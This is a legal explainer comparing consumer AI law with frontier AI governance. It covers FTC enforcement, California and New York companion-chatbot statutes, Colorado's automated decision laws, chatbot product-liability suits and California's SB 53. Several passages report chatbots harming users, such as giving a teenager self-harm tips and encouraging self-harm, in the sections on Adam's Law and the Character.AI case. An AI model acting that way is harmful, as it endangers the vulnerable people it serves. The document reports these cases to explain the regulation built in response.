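# Consumer AI law and frontier AI governance: how they differ and where they overlap

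## What are consumer AI law and frontier AI governance?

Consumer AI law and frontier AI governance are two bodies of rules for companies that make, sell or use artificial intelligence. Consumer AI law protects people who buy or use AI products, as well as people whom employers, lenders or landlords assess with them. Frontier AI governance puts duties on the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Its main purpose is to prevent disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to create. The victims of such an attack may never have used the model.

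Neither name has a fixed legal meaning. Lawyers, reporters and legislators use both loosely, so the only safe way to classify a law is to read its provisions. Still, the division is familiar. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) sorted state bills into those on frontier models and those on other risky applications, such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, covers three topics: how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

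### Who trains the model and who sells the app

Suppose a lab trains a large language model. Another company pays for access and builds a tutoring app on it, adding a screen where pupils type, instructions that limit the model to schoolwork, and a record of past lessons. A family pays a monthly subscription to use the app. The trained network is the model, the working app is the system, and what the family subscribes to is the service. The lab is the developer, and the tutoring company is the deployer (called the "operator" in some statutes). One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public.

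The European Union's AI Act also separates models from systems. According to a recital in *AI Act Documents*, a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. The distinction matters in practice because legislators try to give model providers and system providers different duties, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes. The paper also warns that terms from earlier kinds of machine learning fit large language models poorly.

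Key terms also change meaning from one statute to the next. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier law, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the lab deploys its model when it gives the tutoring company access. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines it as using a high-risk system, which the developer's customer typically does. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the tutoring company is itself a "provider" because it puts a system on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, such as a school. The family is not a deployer because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

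### Four questions that tell the two apart

Four questions are usually enough to classify a new statute as consumer AI law or frontier AI governance: whom does it bind, what brings them under it, whose harm counts, and when does it apply?

Consumer AI law applies to anyone who offers AI to individuals or uses it to evaluate them. A company comes under it because of a product or practice: a chatbot that poses as a friend, a score that helps decide who gets a flat, or a false claim in an advertisement. The law is concerned with harm to particular people, such as the child who talks to the chatbot or the applicant who is refused the flat. Most of the duties begin when the product reaches those people, and much of the enforcement comes only after something has gone wrong. If the tutoring app told a pupil that it was a real person with feelings, the tutoring company would have a problem under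 consumer law regardless of the size of the underlying model.

Frontier AI governance places duties on the developer. Whether they apply depends on the model, and in American state law mainly on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The rules address harm to the public at large. SB 53, for example, covers "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Some duties fall due at or before a model's release, and others cover models that the developer uses only inside the company. If its model were large enough, the lab in the example would owe some of these duties before the tutoring company or the family became involved.

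The questions classify rules, and the same company can be subject to both kinds. For example, OpenAI trains frontier models, and eight states sued it under their consumer protection laws in October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### The main members of each family

The oldest part of consumer AI law is the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in the Federal Trade Commission Act and similar state statutes, which does not mention AI. Frazier (2025), in *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?*, calls the state versions technology-agnostic, and state attorneys general already enforce them against AI companies. The newer part consists of statutes about particular products. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states that had passed laws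 on companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that maintain a human-like relationship with the user. At least eight other state laws cover only mental health chatbots.

The frontier family is smaller, and part of it is not law at all, which is why "governance" is the better word for it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covers most of the members:

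- California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as RAISE, which resembles it.
- Illinois's SB 315, which adds an independent outside check.
- The part of the EU's AI Act on the most powerful general-purpose models, together with a voluntary Code of Practice that spells out how to comply.
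- The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promises that leading AI companies signed in May 2024.
- Agreements under which five American developers let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release.

Automated decision laws, which cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or insurance, fall between consumer AI law and frontier AI governance. The current example is the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), whose duties start on January 1, 2027. It protects individuals, but it stretches the word "consumer" to cover them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) counts employees and job applicants as consumers, along with anyone else a business evaluates for access to an opportunity in Colorado when making such a decision. A rejected applicant therefore counts as a consumer despite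 having bought nothing and perhaps never having seen the software. The act also requires developers to give deployers technical documentation on intended uses, training data and known limits, so its duties extend up the supply chain towards the developers that frontier laws cover.

The Colorado law is still much closer to consumer law on the four questions. A developer must provide the documentation because someone uses its technology to influence a decision about a person, regardless of the model's size. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, which the state's attorney general pursues under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act.

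### Why the labels are a poor guide

Colorado's earlier attempt at a consumer AI law, passed in 2024, has been misdescribed as frontier regulation. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act is titled *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but Frazier wrote in the legal publication Lawfare in March 2025 that the act "aims to regulate frontier AI models". The quickest way to check that description is to compare the act with SB 53, which does regulate frontier models.

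| Question | Colorado's 2024 act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Businesses in Colorado that develop or use a high-risk system | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model |
| What brings them under it? | The system makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a decision about education, work, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services | More than 10^26 operations of training compute, with extra duties for companies above $500 million in yearly revenue |
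| Whose harm counts? | Colorado residents who suffer algorithmic discrimination | The public, in an incident with mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
| When does it act? | When a business supplies or uses the system, with notice to the person before a decision and reasons after an unfavourable one | At or before release, and during internal use |

The 2024 definitions don't depend on compute, cost or capability. A five-person firm with a tool for ranking job applications would have come under the duty of care against discrimination. The act excluded technology that answers people's questions in natural language, provided that a use policy barred discriminatory or harmful content and nobody used the technology as a substantial factor in one of the listed decisions. An ordinary chatbot running on the most powerful model could therefore have stayed outside the high-risk rules.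 It would have had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, as would a chatbot on a pharmacy's website. *Navigating New Frontiers*, a comparison of the act with the EU's by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes the act's position as "No specific requirements for general-purpose AI models."

The slip has an innocent explanation, since the act covered developers as well as deployers, and frontier laws also use the word "developer". The act could also have applied to a frontier model inside a hiring tool, though the reason would have been its use in hiring. The remark is an aside in Frazier's article, whose argument that attorneys general should enforce existing consumer law does not depend on it. Colorado replaced the act with the automated decision law in May 2026, weeks before the act's postponed start on June 30, and Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the act will never take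 effect.

Levy makes the opposite mistake, describing state legislatures as using "state consumer protection laws" to rein in both chatbots and rogue frontier models. California gave that reading a little support by placing SB 53 in its Business and Professions Code and mentioning consumer protection in one of the act's opening findings. But the act's duties concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a company could meet all of them while misleading its customers about the price.

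### How the split came about

The case for separate frontier rules took shape in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI openly favoured licensing powerful models at the time. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI labs, universities and think tanks, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a means of enforcement, possibly licences. It gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is released, and the capabilities spread quickly. It left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, on the view that more targeted rules may suit them better.

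"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) describes its own definition of a frontier model as too imprecise for regulators to use, and suggests a very large amount of training compute as a first way to find candidates. It also recommends making frontier rules one part of a broader set of policies, with urgent attention to the harms of existing systems, so the idea of two complementary bodies of rules was present early on. President Biden's executive order of the same year set a number for the compute threshold, and CSIS found that most state bills still use it as their reference point.

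California's SB 1047 brought the disagreement over where to draw the line into the open. The bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to take precautions against catastrophic harm, with a new state Board of Frontier Models overseeing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the choice as one between a threshold based on cost and computation and an assessment of a system's actual risks. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it".

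That is close to the logic of the Colorado act, signed four months earlier by that state's governor, which regulates AI according to its use, regardless of the model's size. But Newsom also worried that small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, a concern about catastrophe that has little to do with consumers. He also agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a disaster before acting.

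A year later to the day, he signed SB 53, which made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The new law required much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, but it kept a compute threshold, so the model-based approach won on the point that had divided the two sides. In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then require more legislation. New York enacted RAISE that December, and Illinois followed in 2026.

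In consumer legislation, state lawmakers retreated from broad attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, as ABC News reported, and proposed narrower bills, many of them about chatbots. By February, JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) was calling 2026 "the year of the chatbot bill". The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) puts the year's total at almost 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Nine of the twelve companion chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues counted at the start of September don't take effect until 2027.

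California's September laws include a limit on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Another of the laws requires chatbot developers to assess a model's risks to children and submit to an independent audit, a method that Illinois had just chosen for frontier developers. On October 28, New York banned a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that states were moving past disclosures and crisis protocols and had begun to regulate chatbot design.

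## What must companies do when they offer AI to individuals?

An American company that offers AI to individuals must comply with the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces against most kinds of business. Newer state statutes add specific duties, and courts have begun to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product that can be defective.

### Deception and unfairness

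The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Suppose the company behind the tutoring app advertises that child psychologists have tested it, when none has. A parent could reasonably believe the claim and subscribe because of it, so the advertisement would be deceptive even if the app never harmed a pupil.

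In a recent case, the FTC alleged that Cox Media Group and two other firms deceived their customers with false claims about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service. Cox had promoted the service as a way to aim advertisements at people according to what they said near their phones and other devices. Orders that the FTC (2026) finalized in August require the three firms to pay $930,000 in total. Because they settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The charge was that customers did not get what the firms had advertised, so the capability of the underlying AI did not matter.

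A practice can be unfair even if the company says nothing false. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), which Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main ground for its decision.

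In December 2023 the FTC brought an unfairness case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in its stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the software produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Those customers had little chance of avoiding the injury, because Rite Aid had not told them about the software. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

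If the FTC brought a case over a chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm, the company would probably have a stronger defense on benefits than on injury. The injury is plainly substantial, and a child could not be expected to foresee it. But the company could argue that the features involved, such as memory and a warm tone, help many other users. The FTC's response would be stronger if a cheap safeguard could have prevented the harm without removing those features.

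In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas, which are demands for evidence and not charges, to OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In each subpoena, which ran to more than 50 pages, the FTC requested marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). That combination suits a deception inquiry because investigators can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew.

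The FTC has also tried to use the deception rule against state AI laws. In a proposed policy statement, it warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with legislation in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The 1983 test would also be an obstacle, because the FTC would have to show that reasonable users expected unadjusted answers and that the difference mattered to them. That would be difficult if the company had disclosed the adjustment.

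### California's rules for companion chatbots

The FTC's tests apply to any product, while California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, imposes specific duties on operators of companion chatbots. An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. In the earlier example, the tutoring company would be an operator, but the lab would not be unless it also offered a chatbot to the public.

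The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The act exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that can't discuss sensitive or unrelated topics, and voice assistants that don't form relationships.

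A product can meet this definition even if nobody markets it as a friend. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because they can recall past conversations and meet social needs when a user prompts them to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that even the exempt categories are uncertain. For example, it is unclear whether a customer's repeated exchanges with a bot amount to a "sustained" relationship. The tutoring app remembers past lessons, so whether it is covered might depend on how well its instructions keep it to schoolwork when a lonely pupil wants to talk about something else.

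For users of any age, SB 243 requires an operator to:

- say clearly that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled;
- keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish its details;
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The second duty has the most severe consequence, because an operator without a protocol may not let the chatbot engage with users. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will post data from the reports. The referral count will show how often the safeguard worked, but the act doesn't require operators to report how many conversations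 it failed in.

Under SB 243, an operator has extra duties to users it knows are minors. It must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Limiting these duties to known minors is a weakness, because an operator that never asks a user's age has less to do than one that checks.

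California's second chatbot statute, SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, closes that gap. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, as Lecher reports. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the main protections for children. App developers will receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. For chatbots used in a web browser, draft state regulations would allow methods such as facial age estimation and government identification, but Eichen and Leong note that a user's own word would not count as proof.

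The chaptered text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), goes much further into product design than SB 243 did:

| Matter | SB 243's rules for known minors | Adam's Law, for operators that admit children |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Break reminder every three hours | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day |
| Memory and notifications | No rule | Lasting memory of past conversations and push notifications off by default |
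| Who can change the settings | The act does not say | Only a parent with a linked account |
| What the chatbot must not do | Produce sexually explicit images, or tell a minor to engage in sexual conduct | Fourteen kinds of conduct, including simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, and excessive flattery |
| Checks before release | None | A written risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risks it identifies |
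| Outside checks | None | An independent audit by 2029 and every two years afterwards, with smaller operators exempt until 2032 |

Adam's Law requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the conduct it forbids, but they don't have to guarantee prevention. That is probably part of why it passed more easily than a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, hours after he signed a chatbot law. The vetoed bill would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the bots wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). No developer of a language model can easily promise that, and OpenAI supported Adam's Law.

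An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm may choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It must tell a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. This widely reported provision is weaker than it sounds in some coverage. Lecher, for example, writes that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

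The dates also leave a six-month gap in the rules for children. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the new design rules don't start until July 1. On a plain reading, until then operators would owe children only the notices and self-harm protocol they owe every user. They would not have to remind children to take breaks, and no rule would specifically cover sexual content.

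### New York and the laws of 2026

New York's first AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, two months before SB 243. Like SB 243, it requires operators to remind users regularly that they are talking to AI, and to refer them to crisis services when the operator identifies a risk of self-harm, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York requires the reminders for users of all ages, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, whereas SB 243 requires them only for known minors. New York's law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, while SB 243 lets an injured user sue. In October 2026, New York banned some features for minors, which brings its law closer to the design rules in Adam's Law.

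In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) list eleven states that had chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. They describe the statutes as broadly similar. Disclosure and self-harm protocols recur, but some states have added less common rules. Connecticut, with narrow exceptions, prohibits offering minors a companion bot that could foreseeably provide mental health services. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado restricts claims about services from licensed professionals, including lawyers and dietitians. Colorado's law, now called the Chatbot Safety Act, also requires age estimation for publicly available conversational AI services.

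The definitions have attracted heavy lobbying because a few words can exempt a whole product from a law. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely followed a new Oregon law. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service. A stand-alone chatbot app would have to follow the rules under that wording, while a similar assistant inside a search engine or social network might not. Transformer named Google and Meta among the companies that could benefit.

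Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. The shared wording suggests some coordination, but Transformer found no document showing that Google had drafted it, and neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had consistently asked lawmakers for the same things. Four of the six states had a chatbot law by June, but bills change before they pass. One source told Transformer that amendments might remove Colorado's exemptions.

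The same bills shared SB 243's problem with age. Hawaii's rules for minors would have applied only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age, and Arizona's only to minors with an account. Jai Jaisimha, who co-founded the Transparency Coalition, called these provisions a "technical loophole". Bagchi, by contrast, objected that companies can't verify age without invading privacy. Adam's Law requires operators to check ages anyway, unless they treat every user as a child.

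### Colorado's automated decision laws

Chatbot laws protect people who use chatbots, whereas Colorado's 2024 act was meant to protect people whom AI helps to judge. An employer using an AI hiring tool would have had to run a risk management programme and assess the tool's impact at least once a year to meet its duty of care against discrimination. A rejected applicant would have been entitled to the reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

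Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025), in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, point out that the act required developers to test for discrimination but not for accuracy. A tool that made equally bad predictions about every group might have passed.

Colorado replaced the act before any of these duties began. Businesses in many industries had wanted changes, and the reporter Jesse Paul said in Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* that every big lobbyist in the state seemed to have a client on the bill. They all wanted different things, and the negotiations failed. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026, then passed the replacement. The replacement's duties had not begun by early December 2026 either, so neither version was in force then.

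A Coloradan rejected by an algorithm that month still had some protection. Federal and state discrimination law applied to the decision, and a 2021 Colorado statute bars insurers from proxy discrimination. This means using data that stands in for a protected characteristic, as when shopping habits reliably predict someone's religion. But the applicant had no right under either AI act to an explanation or an appeal.

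California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is narrower. It would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss a worker solely on the output of an automated system. If the employer relied primarily on that output, a human would have to corroborate it. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September 2026. No other state had such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

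### When a chatbot counts as a product

A company can comply with every statute above and still face a lawsuit over an injury. The duties in SB 243 and Adam's Law expressly add to those under other law. The most important older law is product liability, mostly judge-made state law under which a maker can owe compensation for a defective product even if the maker was not careless in the ordinary sense.

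The two kinds of defect that matter for chatbots are defective design and failure to warn. In many states, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design. The family of a user who died might argue that the company should have checked ages, limited sessions, or made the chatbot drop a fictional role when a user mentioned suicide. California also lets a plaintiff prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A failure-to-warn claim concerns whether reasonable warnings, perhaps to parents about emotional dependence, would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

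All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product, and courts have traditionally not treated ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable under product liability law because the alleged defect lay in the book's ideas, though it suggested that software might count as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a risk score used in New Jersey's bail decisions was not a product under the state's product liability statute.

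The main ruling on a companion chatbot went mostly against the company. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims of defective design and failure to warn. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Under that distinction, a missing age check is a defect, while the content of a particular message may count as expression. The way a chatbot responds to despair will be harder to classify, because it results from the app's design but consists of words. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, a theory that could make a company liable for harm caused by an app that uses its model.

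Conway's order was an early decision by one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The case never reached a jury because Google and Character.AI settled it, along with other suits, in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Character.AI and Meta have barred minors from their AI chatbots. Kentucky's attorney general has since sued Character.AI over alleged harm to children. Lawsuits and the threat of them may therefore have led companies to change their products before any court found one defective.

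Consumer groups want legislatures to settle the question. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill with more than 70 endorsing organizations, starts from the premise that chatbots are products whose makers should be liable for injuries, as the maker of a faulty airbag is. The comparison is most convincing when a company left out a safeguard. It is weaker for conversation, which, unlike an airbag, may express ideas.

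### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new AI statutes argue that existing laws already cover the most worrying harms. Babwah Brennen and colleagues tested that claim in housing, employment, lending, insurance and the information environment, and found considerable support for it. The Fair Housing Act applies to a landlord's screening software as it does to the landlord's own judgment. A lender that uses an algorithm must still give specific reasons for refusing credit, and in 2023 the federal consumer finance regulator said there was "no special exemption for artificial intelligence". Officials in California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Oregon have said they can prosecute biased AI outcomes under general consumer protection law.

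The authors also found gaps, several of which come from rules that assume a human decision-maker. Most insurance laws prohibit only intentional discrimination, which is hard to prove when nobody can explain exactly how a model reached its result. Antitrust law usually requires proof of an agreement, but landlords who use the same pricing software can raise rents together without speaking to one another. As of September 2025, no state required insurers to tell customers that AI had helped set a price or review a claim.

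Enforcement can also weaken while the statute stays the same. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended them. The order doesn't change the Civil Rights Act or the Supreme Court's reading of it, but someone relying on the doctrine may have to go to court without an agency's help.

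Babwah Brennen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that general consumer laws are typically reactive and do not require audits, impact assessments or disclosures about training data. "Reactive" is slightly too strong for federal law, because a practice can be unfair if it is "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC can act before anyone is injured. But it must still find the practice and bring a case. No general statute would have required a chatbot company to prepare a self-harm protocol in advance or count its crisis referrals.

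The claim that existing law suffices is therefore more convincing for punishing harm than for preventing it. It is strongest for fraud and open discrimination, where AI changes little besides the method. It is weakest for companion chatbots, because the harm can build up over months of private conversation and may become known only after a death.

### Who can sue, and what they can recover

A right is worth less to the injured person if only a government lawyer can enforce it. The FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue, though the FTC sometimes obtains refunds for them. The newer laws vary widely:

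| Rule | Who can enforce it | What a harmed person can recover |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The FTC | Nothing directly |
| State laws on unfair or deceptive practices | State attorneys general and, in most states, consumers | Varies by state |
| SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and a court order |
| Adam's Law | Public prosecutors, plus a harmed child or the child's parent for some violations | Actual damages, legal fees and a court order |
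| New York's 2025 companion law | The attorney general | Nothing under the statute itself |
| Colorado's automated decision law, from 2027 | The attorney general | Nothing through the attorney general's action itself, unless a court orders restitution |
| Product liability | The injured person or the family | Compensation for the injury or death |

SB 243's minimum of $1,000 matters because emotional harm is hard to value in money. A teenager who chatted for nine hours without a reminder could argue that the operator had broken the rule three times and claim $3,000, provided the teenager had suffered some real injury. Each user's claim would be small, but the total could be large for a company with millions of users.

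Adam's Law gives children more protection but makes it harder for them to sue. It removes the fixed minimum damages for violations of the rules it replaces. A claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress, and one for financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings or the forbidden conduct, but not over a missing risk assessment or a failure to check ages. Only prosecutors can pursue those violations, and they can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

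Other states are also divided over whether to let individuals sue. Orrick lists Oregon and Washington among those that let individuals sue chatbot providers for fixed damages, and the Future of Privacy Forum records a Michigan bill, passed by one chamber, that would let both individuals and the attorney general sue. Some of the bills that Transformer examined left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Business groups have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous claims. Jaisimha responded that many attorneys general lack the staff to enforce such laws and often have to ask for funding.

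## What must frontier developers do under state law?

Drafters of chatbot laws disagree about whether to allow private lawsuits, but such lawsuits play little part in state frontier law. The frontier statutes of California, New York and Illinois leave fines to public authorities, and none gives an injured member of the public a new right to sue. California's SB 53 came first and has applied since January 1, 2026. The other two states copied most of its wording, so this section covers SB 53 in full and then the changes New York and Illinois made.

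### A year under SB 53

If the lab behind the tutoring app trained its model with more than 10^26 operations and took in more than $500 million last year, it would be a large frontier developer. It would have to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it.

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must address. These include how the lab decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it makes sure that its staff carry out the plan. But the act doesn't require any particular answer. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, describes it as "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no standards for what the documents must contain. A lab could comply whether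 it treats a model as dangerous once it gives a novice useful help with a pathogen or only once it can guide the novice through the whole project.

A lab must publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new frontier model or substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. The act allows a developer to provide this information in a system card or model card, a long technical document that many labs already publish with each model.

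The lab may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act doesn't specify who may inspect it, though the attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation.

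Between releases, the lab must report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The lab must also review its framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A developer that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold owes much less:

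| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish, follow and review it |
| Report with each new model | Basic product information | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
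| Public statements | No misleading claims about catastrophic risk | No misleading claims about following the framework |
| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff, and a notice of their rights | An anonymous internal channel for concerns |
| Fine for a violation | None in the act | Up to $1 million |

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to include risk assessments in their transparency reports. Summaries of the act sometimes miss the distinction between large frontier developers and others. Future of Privacy Forum, for example, writes that all frontier developers must include the assessments.

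### Employees who report a danger

Companies choose what to put in their published documents, so the act also protects employees who know more. Frontier developers of any size may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for raising certain concerns, or use a contract to prevent the employee from raising them. Covered employees are only those whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

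The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, which makes this the only part of SB 53 that private individuals can enforce. If a company dismisses a safety researcher who wrote to the attorney general, for example, she must show that her letter was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief during the case and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

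Large developers must also run an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and, at least once a quarter, share the disclosures with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

SB 53 defines "covered employee" narrowly. A salesperson who comes across an alarming test result would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects employees who report violations of law, including violations of SB 53. Legislators removed contractors from the bill in September 2025, though Future of Privacy Forum's summary still lists them as protected. Their removal matters because labs often bring in outside specialists to test their models, and those specialists may be the first to see problems.

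Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that existing law was enough and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective because researchers in the field disagree about what is risky. The objection about subjectivity is fair when an employee warns of a future disaster, but much weaker when an employee reports that the company ignored its own framework, because the employee can compare a written commitment with what the company did.

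### Fines

Only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty under SB 53. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation.

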